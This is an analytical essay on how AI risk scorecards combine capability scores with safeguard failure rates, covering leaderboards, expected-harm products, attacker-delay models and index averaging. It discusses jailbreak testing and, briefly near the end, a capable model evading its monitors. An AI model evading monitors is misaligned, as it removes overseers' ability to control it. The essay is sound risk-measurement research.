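Published scorecards differ a great deal in what they add, and therefore in what they allow to offset what. The security company F5 comes closest to adding safeguards and capability directly. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) give each model a security score out of 100 for resisting attacks, a percentage for performance on general benchmarks, and a "risk-to-performance ratio". Despite its name, this figure behaves like a weighted sum with 60% of the weight on security and 40% on performance. Four of the ten rows from August 2026 illustrate the fit:

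| Model | Security | Performance | 0.6 × security + 0.4 × performance | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.01 | 59.90% | 0.828 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.68 | 56.30% | 0.793 | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.40 | 23.70% | 0.679 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.56 | 45.60% | 0.726 | 0.73 |

The weights are inferred, because F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) describes the ratio as showing the trade-off between safety and performance but gives no formula. The inference is fairly secure. If the weights add up to one, only a security weight between about 59.8% and 60.2% reproduces all ten August rows. The same formula fits all ten rows for September 2025 in F5's *CASI Leaderboard* (2025). It does not fit some other rows. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models has a published ratio of 0.77 in May 2026, but the formula gives 0.71.

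With these weights, 1 point of security is worth 1.5 points of performance. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 was about 14 points less secure than Claude Haiku 4.5, so it needed about 21 more points of performance to match Haiku's ratio. It had nearly 27 more, so its ratio was higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.65. In September 2025, GPT-5 ranked only seventh of the ten listed models on security but had the highest ratio.

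These results make sense for F5's intended reader, a company choosing a model to use. Capability counts in a model's favour because the buyer benefits from it. Used as a risk score, the ratio would give models a better score for being able to do more harm. If the four invented models' capability scores were F5 performance scores, and their s values were security scores, A would get 0.93, D 0.60, C 0.53 and B 0.10. D would come second best, although no form that counts capability as danger ranks any model as riskier than D.

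The leaderboard also gives a real example of an exchange rate that changed while the weights stayed the same. Eight models appear in the main security tables for both January and March 2026, and the published performance of all eight fell between those months, by 25% to 47%. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 59.90% to 43.10%. Released models do not all become less able at once, so the performance measure most likely changed. The March rows still fit weights of 60% for security and 40% for performance. If the new measure was simply harder, one point of performance represented more ability than before but still offset only two-thirds of a point of security.

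The Center for AI Safety makes a different choice in its Risk Index, which leaves general capability out and reports it on separate leaderboards. At its launch in late 2025, the Risk Index averaged six tests:

- how useful the model is for answering biology questions that could also help someone do harm
- how easily attackers can jailbreak it when it works as an agent
- how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions
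- how easily pressure gets it to state falsehoods deliberately
- how often it deceives or exploits others in text-based scenarios
- how often it takes harmful actions in text adventure games

In a plain average, ten points on any of these tests can offset ten points on any other. A model can therefore become ten points more helpful with hazardous biology and keep the same average by becoming ten points less overconfident about academic questions. Few people would knowingly accept that exchange. Claude Opus 4.5's average of 33.6, the best at launch, could come from 33.6 on every test, or from the worst possible score on two tests and almost perfect scores on the other four. Readers therefore need the six results as well as the average. The biology test may also mix ability with protection, because a model can do well on it either by refusing or by not knowing the answer.

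The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) averages grades for companies instead of test results for models. In the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that each expert could weight as they chose, and the index averaged their assessments. Anthropic came first with 2.66, which the index reports as a C+ on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. It got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, meaning its plans and research for preventing AI from causing a global catastrophe. Its other five letter grades average 2.8, enough for a B−, so the D+ lowers its overall grade by about one step. The institute singles out existential safety as a pressing need. Meta got an F in that area and a D+ overall.

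The exchange rates here are partly hidden. Watermarking of AI-generated content and military use of AI both count towards the grade for current harms, but each expert decides how much of one makes up for the other, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Converting the letter grades to numbers adds more exchange rates. On the usual American scale, going from an F to a D− adds 0.7 points, while every other step adds 0.3 or 0.4. When these numbers are averaged, moving up from an F therefore counts about twice as much as any other one-step improvement, a choice that may be sensible.

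SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, publishes its weights. Its scorecard for written safety policies has 65 weighted criteria, and companies' totals run from 8% to about a third. The company that got 14% for risk modelling, which carries 40% of the weight in its group of criteria, could still reach 65.6% for the group with full marks on everything else. High marks currently mask little because no company has many of them, but masking would become a more serious worry if companies improved on the easier criteria first. To make its weights exchange rates based on actual judgments, SaferAI would need 64 separate comparisons of the kind that produced two incompatible answers for c and f.

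### What adding does well

Despite these problems, a sum has advantages, and the main one is probably transparency. Anyone with a calculator can check it, and ten published rows were enough to recover weights that F5 had not stated. A sum also splits into the contributions of its inputs. D's mean of 0.75 consists of 0.45 from capability and 0.30 from safeguard failure. When GPT-5.5's ratio on the F5 Labs leaderboard rose from 0.55 to 0.67 between June and July 2026, its security score contributed about 0.08 of the rise and its performance score about 0.05. A product is harder to split this way because the effect of a change in one input depends on the level of the other.

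Measurement noise also has little effect on a sum. Suppose A's true failure rate is 0.05, but only three of the testers' 100 attempts succeed instead of the expected five. The mean drops only from 0.475 to 0.465, while the product drops 40%, from 0.045 to 0.027. However, real changes also have little effect on a sum. If A's failure rate doubled to 0.10, twice as many harmful requests would get through, but the mean would rise only to 0.50.

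Zeros cause less trouble for the same reason. Lonkar gives the standard formula for how high an error rate could be when testers have seen no errors in n independent trials. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that stops all 100 attempts in a test could still have a failure rate of just under 3%, or about one attempt in 34. Recording that rate as zero instead of 0.03 lowers the mean by only 0.015, but it makes the product zero, as if the model could never do any harm. A sum is therefore less affected by this error when testers have made too few attempts to measure a rare failure.

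Adding works best when several measurements are repeated readings of the same thing. Suppose testers run five rounds of 100 similar attempts on A and record 3, 5, 8, 4 and 5 successes. The average, 5, is a better estimate of the failure rate than any single round. Compensation is desirable here because a lucky round should offset an unlucky one. The results share a unit, so the one-for-one exchange rate is not arbitrary. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging n readings divides the typical error by the square root of n.

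An average of closely related benchmarks can hide fairly little, as with the refusal tests HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, whose results agree closely. It therefore seems reasonable to average similar tests to get c, and to do the same for f. Averaging c with f seems much harder to justify, because capability and robustness are only weakly related.

Even within f, testers should check that the measurements are repeats of the same test. Averaging over different jailbreak techniques, or over crude and expert attackers, can hide the one that succeeds.

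## Multiplying: the score as an estimate of expected harm

Multiplying capability by the safeguard failure rate is easier to justify than averaging the two because, under certain conditions, the product is proportional to a model's expected harm. These conditions are fairly strict, but testers can check some of them.

### From probability to a product

Suppose people make N attempts a year to use a model for one kind of attack. An attempt does damage only if the safeguards fail and the attacker then succeeds with the model's help. The chance that both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. If a success does damage H on average, then

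Expected harm per year = N × P(safeguards fail) × P(success | safeguards fail) × H

where the vertical bar means "given that". The two probabilities are f and c, as long as testers measure them that way, so the formula becomes N × H × c × f. With 1,000 attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $45 million for A, $90 million for B, $225 million for C and $540 million for D.

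The formula holds even if the two events are not independent, as long as c is the success rate among attempts that get past the safeguards. If experts get through more often than novices, testers who measure c with novices will underestimate it. Also, f has to be the failure rate per attempt, not per message, because one attempt may include many messages.

A score can leave out N and H only if they are the same for every model. If ten times as many attackers use A as use C, A's expected harm is twice C's, even though its product is a fifth as large. The damage per success may differ too, since a more capable model might help with bigger attacks.

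*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common limits for AI companies and includes a multiplier for how people get access to a model. The multiplier is 1 for a model that is open to the public through its developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for a model that anyone can download, because people can then strip out its protections. For public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the paper's illustrative estimate of the added harm from cyberattacks is $67.9 billion a year. Restrictions and safeguards would have to cut the multiplier to about 0.015 to bring the estimate below $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves. They present 0.015 as a target for auditors to check and don't claim that any existing safeguards meet it.

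Some attackers would succeed without AI, and a model's score should not include their successes. Let c₀ be the chance of success without the model, and suppose that attackers whom the safeguards block carry on without it. The chance of success per attempt is then f × c + (1 − f) × c₀. Subtracting c₀ gives

Added risk = f × (c − c₀)

This is still a product, but the capability factor is now the increase in the attacker's chances. If c₀ is 0.08, the added risk is 0.041 for A and 0.018 for B. B's risk was twice A's under the plain product and is now less than half of A's, because B barely improves on what attackers could do without it.

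### What better safeguards are worth

When the score is a product rather than a sum, the same improvement in safeguards lowers it more for a more capable model, because a change of Δf in the failure rate changes the product by c × Δf. An increase in capability also raises the score more when safeguards are weak. A rise of 0.05 in capability adds 30 successes per thousand attempts on D and 2.5 on A.

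The substitution rate of a product is f / c, so it differs from model to model. Proportions are easier to work with. If capability doubles, the failure rate must halve to keep the product the same. If A's capability rises from 0.90 to 1.00, its developer must cut the failure rate from 0.05 to 0.045 to keep the product at 0.045. Keeping the equally weighted mean at 0.475 would require a failure rate of −0.05, which is impossible.

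### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put numbers into a formula of this kind. The project, led by SaferAI, covers nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the researchers multiply four factors:

Expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

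The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attack tactics, and estimated the chance of completing each step given that the attacker had completed the previous one. They first used past incidents and expert review to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI.

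The researchers next estimated how AI changes the factors, using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, giving estimates before and after a group discussion. These experts covered only one scenario, in which criminals extort small companies with ransomware, because it alone needed about 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. They then ran simulations that drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them.

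In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage rose when attackers had AI as capable as the best models of autumn 2025. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. The simulated experts' estimates allowed for AI tools misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down. Their ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average wherever the baseline included a small chance of very large values. The narrower ranges are an artefact of the method, so the falls are weak evidence that AI makes these attackers less dangerous.

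Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario for small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Multiplication widens such gaps. Three of the four factors are quantities, and if each were 70% too low, the product would be 97% too low.

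Errors can also be correlated, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert puts f at 0.02 and c at 0.50, while another puts them at 0.10 and 0.90. Multiplying the average f by the average c gives 0.042, but the average of the experts' two products is 0.050. To avoid this underestimate, Murray and colleagues drew all the factors in each simulation from the same expert's estimates.

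Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparisons. That seems right, although comparisons between scenarios also depend mostly on simulated experts. The results for "current" AI are also out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected the benchmark as too easy because the best score was about 93%. Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from an AI that could solve every task they used, and it was considerably higher.

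The nine models do not account for safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, because determined attackers could get past most protections at the time. They say that one could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which is the same as f. Adding it would be fairly simple, and it becomes more important as safeguards improve.

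The main advantage of such models may be that people can prove them wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If no rise appears in the yearly figures, reviewers know to look for the mistake. A prediction that AI will help attackers "significantly" is much harder to check.

### Safeguards that cost attackers time

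Safeguards often delay attackers instead of stopping them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could convert this delay into an estimate of risk. The developer would pay a red team, a group of people who try to break the safeguards, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer would record how long each person takes and grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. A separate test would measure how much time account bans add.

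The calculation needs several other inputs, mostly from experts on the type of attack:

- N is the number of attempts per year, and H is the expected damage per success.
- g(t) describes how many days attackers are willing to spend.
- p(t) is the chance of success after t days. It has three versions: with no AI assistant (none), with an unprotected one (pre) and with a protected one (post).
- Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with the unprotected assistant.
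- e(r) is the number of days it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

In this notation, the added risk U is

U = R_post − R_none

R_none = N × H × ∫ p_none(t) g(t) dt

R_post = N × H × ∫ p_post(t) g(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + e(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The integrals average the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The last equation applies the delay. Making r requests takes r/Q days with the unprotected assistant, and e(r) days longer with the protected one, for the same chance of success. (The paper prints p_pre in the second equation, where its definitions call for p_none. This is presumably a slip, since it would give an assistant with no safeguards an added risk of zero.)

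In one simple case, the risk with safeguards is exactly a product of two scores. Suppose an attack succeeds once someone has worked on it for t₀ days with an unprotected model, and the safeguards add e days. An attempt then succeeds if the attacker is willing to spend at least t₀ + e days. Suppose also that willingness follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share of attackers willing to spend at least t days is exp(−t/30). The share who succeed is

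exp(−(t₀ + e)/30) = exp(−t₀/30) × exp(−e/30)

The first factor depends only on the model's ability and the second only on its safeguards, so they can serve as c and f. The table converts the four invented models' scores into days. Its last column uses a heavy-tailed distribution instead of the exponential one, with the same mean of 30 days but more very persistent attackers.

| Model | Days without safeguards | Days safeguards add | Total days | Share who succeed, exponential | Share who succeed, heavy-tailed |
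|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| B | 69.1 | 3.2 | 72.2 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| C | 20.8 | 24.0 | 44.7 | 0.225 | 0.161 |
| D | 3.2 | 15.3 | 18.5 | 0.540 | 0.383 |

This also lets us convert hours of jailbreaking into a failure rate. If the roughly seven hours that AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak count as one working day, f is exp(−1/30), or about 0.97, so the delay would deter hardly anyone who was ready to spend a month. A novice might need much longer than AISI's experts, but might also find or buy someone else's jailbreak.

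With the heavy-tailed distribution, the share of attackers willing to spend at least t days is (30/(30 + t))², and the risk no longer splits into separate factors for capability and safeguards. Under the exponential distribution, 37% of attackers will accept a 30-day delay, however long they have already worked. Under the heavy-tailed one, 25% of those who have just started will accept it, but 56% of those who have already spent 60 days will, because the less patient attackers have given up. The failure rate therefore depends on how long the attack takes, which depends on the model's capability.

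If testers ignored this and scored each part separately, they would get 0.349 × 0.309 = 0.108 for C, a third below the correct 0.161. They could also rank models in the wrong order. An attack that takes 30 days plus 30 days of evasion succeeds in 11.1% of attempts, and one that takes 5 days plus 65 days of evasion succeeds in 9.0%. But multiplying separate scores gives 6.3% for the first and 7.3% for the second.

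Safeguards can remove all the added risk without being perfect, but the product c × f doesn't reflect this, because when c is above zero, the product is zero only if f is zero. Suppose an attacker with no AI assistant would need 80 days. The share who succeed without AI is then 0.069, which is more than A's 0.045, so the formula gives A a negative added risk. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers keep using the assistant even when it slows them down. A sensible attacker would stop using it, and the added risk would be zero. Safeguards therefore remove the added risk as long as getting past them takes more time than the model saves.

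Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its six assumptions are false, although developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. The model still seems better than a simple product when safeguards work mainly by delaying attackers, because it requires developers to estimate how patient attackers are.

### Benchmark scores are not probabilities

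The derivation treats c as a probability of success, but most capability scores are the share of test questions or tasks a model completes correctly. A model that solves 55% of a set of hacking puzzles does not have a 55% chance of breaking into a company. The gap between the score and the real chance of success is proportionally larger for weak models, because real attacks often have several steps.

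Suppose an attack has k steps, the model completes each as often as it passes the benchmark, and one jailbreak is enough for the whole attack. The chance of success is then cᵏ, and the product becomes cᵏ × f:

| Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.113 | 0.486 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.394 |

If an attack has two steps, A is riskier than B, and if it has four, A is also riskier than C. Reliable models have a larger advantage in longer attacks, so the raw benchmark score overstates the risk from weak models relative to strong ones.

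Testers can get closer to a real probability by running the whole attack. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. These shares estimate the probability of success for that network and that amount of computing power. With so few runs, the estimates are very uncertain. A result of 2 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. When the rate is multiplied by the other factors in the score, that range alone makes the highest plausible risk nearly 20 times the lowest.

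Murray and colleagues used expert judgement to convert benchmark scores, which avoids treating a score as a probability but introduces other errors. They concede that no objective data link benchmark results to the factors in their models. One of their experts gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks.

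### Layers that fail together

Developers often protect a model with several layers, such as refusal training and a monitor. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the rate at which they all fail together, but only if the layers fail independently. In that case, two layers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several protections at once. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as a harmless one might fool both the model and the monitor. Let q be each layer's failure rate and β the share of failures that have a common cause. The chance that both layers fail is then about

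βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.10 and β = 0.10, this is 0.010 + 0.0081, or about 1.8%, nearly twice the estimate for independent layers. With a third layer of the same kind, multiplication gives a failure rate of 0.1%, but the real rate would still be about 1.1%, because adding similar layers can't reduce the 1% that comes from common causes.

It is probably safest to attack all the layers together and measure f directly. Clymer and colleagues recommend this for everything except account bans and, in some cases, patches for newly found jailbreaks. When testers have to multiply, they should use conditional rates, such as the share of requests the monitor misses among those the model failed to refuse. If that share is 18%, the combined rate is 0.10 × 0.18 = 1.8%, and testers don't need to estimate β.

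The steps of an attack can be correlated too. A group with the skill to complete one laboratory step is more likely to complete the next. Anterola and colleagues allow for this in their biological model by estimating each step separately for groups of different skill levels, but they ignore the correlation in their cyber model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes another approach, by Perrier, which models the dependence between stages with copulas, functions that link separate probability distributions into a joint one.

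### Attackers who respond

The most serious objection to multiplying comes from research on terrorism. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US disaster agency, presents a widely used formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the likelihood of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. For AI models, threat corresponds to N, vulnerability to c × f, and consequence to H.

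Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that the formula is a poor guide to spending on defences because it leaves out correlations between its factors and uses a fixed probability for the behaviour of intelligent attackers, who adapt to what defenders do. Cox prefers models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that leaves the least risk.

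The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) largely agrees. It finds the product sound for floods, because a storm's path doesn't depend on which levees are weak, but inadequate for terrorism, because terrorists prefer poorly defended targets. As a partial remedy, the review suggests estimating each factor conditional on the others and multiplying those estimates. But this still can't represent feedback, where a choice that changes one factor also changes the rest. The review therefore recommends writing risk as a function of the three factors without specifying that the function is a product.

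Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show with invented data how badly the formula can go wrong. In their example, 46% of type 1 attacks have succeeded, compared with 11% of type 2 attacks, so type 1 seems to need better defences. The attackers know something that the defender doesn't:

| Attackers | Type 1 successes | Type 2 successes |
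|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups are about twice as likely to succeed with type 2. Type 1 looks more dangerous only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. If the defender strengthens defences against type 1 and the attackers switch, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

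Ezell and colleagues defended the product as a useful first indicator and argued that experts can take terrorists' knowledge into account when they estimate probabilities. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reply that experts can't take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. One counterexample does disprove the claim that the product always ranks risks correctly, but invented examples can't show how often it fails in practice.

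Attackers can respond to AI safeguards in the same way. Suppose 25 people a year try to misuse each of the four invented models. The expected number of successes is 25 × (0.045 + 0.09 + 0.225 + 0.54) = 22.5. D's developer then cuts the failure rate of D's safeguards from 0.60 to 0.05. If no attackers change plans, the total falls to 10.1. If D's 25 attackers all move to C, it falls only to 14.6. The 92% drop in D's score is correct for attackers who still use D, but it overstates how much harm the improvement prevents.

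Cox's objection therefore applies mainly to using a product to predict total harm or decide where to spend money. It applies less to comparing the danger of an attempt on each model, because c × f does not include the number of attackers. But attackers also look for new jailbreaks, so f can rise after testers have measured it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers keep paying people to attack the safeguards after release. They also simulated someone finding a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable limit, longer than the one month they allow the developer to respond.

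### When to multiply

For misuse, multiplying c by f seems justified if c is, or is proportional to, an attacker's chance of success after getting past the safeguards, and f is the failure rate of all the safeguards together against the same kind of attacker. If the number of attempts (N) and the damage per success (H) are also similar across models, the product ranks the models by expected harm. Putting a dollar figure on that harm also requires estimating N and H and subtracting the harm attackers would do without AI.

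Success rates from well-designed jailbreak tests are fairly close to the quantity needed for f. General benchmark scores are much further from the quantity needed for c, and grades such as "low" and "high" can't be used for it at all. Measuring how often people complete a realistic hazardous task, with and without the unprotected model, would therefore probably improve a multiplied score more than another jailbreak benchmark.

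Multiplying is harder to justify for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own actions. A more capable model may be better at evading its monitors, so f may rise with c. A developer can still multiply the two scores, but only after testing the safeguards against that model, since a failure rate measured on a weaker model could be much too low.

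## Geometric means and other forms between a sum and a minimum

Most people who build an index by multiplying its components publish a root of the product instead of the product. With equal powers, the root ranks models in the same order as the product and stays on the same scale as the inputs. If c and f are both 0.5, their geometric mean is 0.5, while their product is 0.25. The geometric mean belongs to a family of averages that includes the ordinary mean, the minimum and the maximum, so someone building a score can choose a form between them.

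### One family of averages

A single number, p, determines which average the formula gives:

M = (w × cᵖ + (1 − w) × fᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the weighted mean. The formula has no value at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, M approaches the weighted geometric mean, cʷ × f^(1 − w). At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. As p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the smaller input, and as p rises towards plus infinity, it approaches the larger one. Here are the four invented models with equal weights:

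| Model | Maximum (p = +∞) | p = 2 | Mean (p = 1) | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Minimum (p = −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.637 | 0.475 | 0.212 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.640 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.476 | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.720 | 0.60 |

As p falls from 1, A's score drops from 0.475 to 0.05, while C's only drops from 0.475 to 0.45. C's two inputs are almost equal, so every average of them is about the same, and p has a large effect only on models with uneven inputs. A ranks as safer than C for any p below 1 and riskier for any p above 1. B ranks as riskier than C on the simple mean (p = 1), but as safer once p falls only slightly, to below about 0.87.

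### How easily one input replaces the other

The substitution rate, which is the fall in the failure rate needed to offset each unit of added capability, is now

[w / (1 − w)] × (f / c)^(1 − p)

At p = 1 the last factor is 1, so the rate is the same for every model. For lower values of p, the rate depends on how uneven the inputs are. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p). It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that accompanies a 1% change in the substitution rate while the score stays the same. When the elasticity is high, one input can easily replace the other.

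When c/f doubles, the substitution rate stays the same if the elasticity is infinite, halves if it is 1, and falls to a quarter of its original value if it is one half.

Suppose A's failure rate rises from 0.05 to 0.06. The last column shows how low its capability would have to be for its score to stay the same.

| p | Elasticity | Form | Capability needed (now 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | Mean | 0.89 |
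| 0.5 | 2 | Between mean and geometric mean | 0.86 |
| 0 | 1 | Geometric mean | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 0.23 |
| −∞ | 0 | Minimum | 0.05 |

With the harmonic mean, A would have to lose three quarters of its capability to offset one more success per hundred attempts. When p is above 1, the elasticity formula gives a negative number and this interpretation no longer works. The larger input then counts for more, so A's score depends mainly on its capability.

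### Balance among goods and among risks

People usually choose a geometric mean to reward balance. Caperna illustrates this in *Aggregation methods*, training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, by scoring food for safety and taste. A dish with 1 for safety and 10 for taste has an arithmetic mean of 5.5, as does one with 9 for safety and 2 for taste. Their geometric means are 3.2 and 4.2. A dish with 5 for both has a mean of 5.0 either way, so it ranks last by arithmetic mean but first by geometric mean. The geometric ranking makes sense here because few people want to eat food that will probably poison them, however good it tastes.

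Caperna also gives a country 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. One more point for water raises the geometric mean by about 4%, while one more for sanitation raises it by about 20%, so the country gains most by improving its lowest score.

With risks, the same formula has the opposite effect. A's inputs are far apart, so its geometric mean is well below its ordinary mean, which makes A look safer. *Composite Indices Construction* (Mazziotta and Pareto, 2020) recommends an upward penalty for imbalance, such as p = 2 or p = 3, when higher index values are worse. At p = 2, A scores 0.637 and C scores 0.476. Multiplying safety scores, as the Systemic Risk Index does, also makes A look worse than C.

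Their advice assumes that imbalance is bad. This is reasonable for an index of poverty, because having enough of one necessity doesn't make up for a severe lack of another. But it seems wrong for AI misuse, because a model's capability being close to its failure rate doesn't make anyone safer. The reason to choose a low p is that an attacker needs both a capable model and a failure of its safeguards, so a low value of either should greatly lower the score.

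With equal weights, the geometric mean ranks models by expected harm whenever the product does. With unequal weights, it generally doesn't, even if someone believes capability is more important. Taking the square root also understates differences in expected harm. D's expected harm is 12 times A's, but its geometric mean is only 3.5 times as high.

The harmonic mean is suitable when effort matters more than the chance of success. Suppose an attacker first looks for a reusable jailbreak, with probability f of finding one on each try, and then repeats the attack until it works, with probability c of success on each try. If the tries are independent, the attacker needs 1/f + 1/c tries on average, and the harmonic mean of f and c is 2 divided by that number. The average is about 21 tries for A and about 4 for C.

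A low p is a poor choice when either input alone can lead to harm. If thieves might remove A's protections, a score of 0.095 would dangerously understate the risk.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known switch between two of these averages is the one that the United Nations Development Programme made in its Human Development Index in 2010. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the old and new formulas:

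Old index = (longevity + schooling + income) / 3

New index = longevity^(1/3) × schooling^(1/3) × income^(1/3)

*An Oddity in the Human Development Index* (Urzúa and Vilbert, 2024) explains that the formula was changed to make the index's three parts less substitutable. Under the old formula, a country could fully make up for short lives with enough extra income.

Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objects that the new formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that it values extra schooling at many times its economic returns. For example, if a poor country scores 0.60 for longevity and 0.30 for income, a 0.01 loss in longevity can be offset by a 0.005 gain in income score, compared with 0.01 under the old formula. A rich country that scores 0.90 for both still needs 0.01. The index also uses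 the logarithm of income, so the same gain in income score takes less money in a poor country.

An index of this kind puts a price on a year of life, even if its makers don't intend it to. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* points out that the Human Development Reports had never explicitly discussed these prices. It notes that critics thought the old index valued longevity too little in poor countries, and that the 2010 changes lowered the value further.

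Critics also objected to the new average's effect on African countries. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a post from NYU's research institute DRI, kept the data the same and changed only the type of average. Scores fell considerably for countries low on the index, which are disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa. In a defence reposted on PelicanWeb, the report's team answered that critics should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions. That is a fair reply to the complaint about Africa, but not to Ravallion's objection to the trade-offs, because those are part of the method's principles.

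An index with better trade-offs can still produce worse rankings. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Ravallion's preferred alternative to the Human Development Index has more sensible trade-offs, but that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. People who build a risk score should therefore check both its trade-offs and its rankings.

The geometric mean's trade-offs between c and f also look extreme. At the margin, a point of failure rate is worth 18 points of capability for A and about 1.1 points for C. With misuse, unlike human development, we can check these trade-offs by counting dangerous answers. For A, one more attempt in a hundred getting past the safeguards adds 0.9 dangerous answers, while one more point of capability adds only 0.05, which is the same ratio of 18.

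### Indices of disaster risk

Indices of disaster risk are the closest relatives of a capability and safeguard score, because they combine a danger with a society's protection against it. The WorldRiskIndex covers 193 countries. As the WorldRiskReport for 2026 describes it, the formula is

Risk = √(exposure × vulnerability)

Exposure covers hazards such as earthquakes, cyclones and floods. Vulnerability covers how easily a society suffers damage and how poorly it can cope and adapt. The WorldRiskReport (2022) combines them in this way on the grounds that risk arises only where both are present.

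INFORM, an index of humanitarian crises that the European Commission runs with UN agencies and other partners, has three parts. Its current formula, from the Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology*, is

Risk = (hazard and exposure)^(1/3) × vulnerability^(1/3) × (lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

If any part is zero, so is the risk. For example, a cyclone poses no risk where nobody lives.

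Japan is a real counterpart to model A. In the 2024 index it had the highest natural hazard score of 191 countries, 8.3 out of 10, but an overall risk of only 2.3, which INFORM classes as low. Natural hazards are only half of the first part of the formula, and conflict is the other half. An earlier version of the WorldRiskIndex multiplied exposure by a sum of three kinds of vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *WorldRiskIndex 2011* (2011) notes that Japan came out as relatively high risk on that index, despite its very low vulnerability. The two indices used different data, so the formulas explain only part of the difference.

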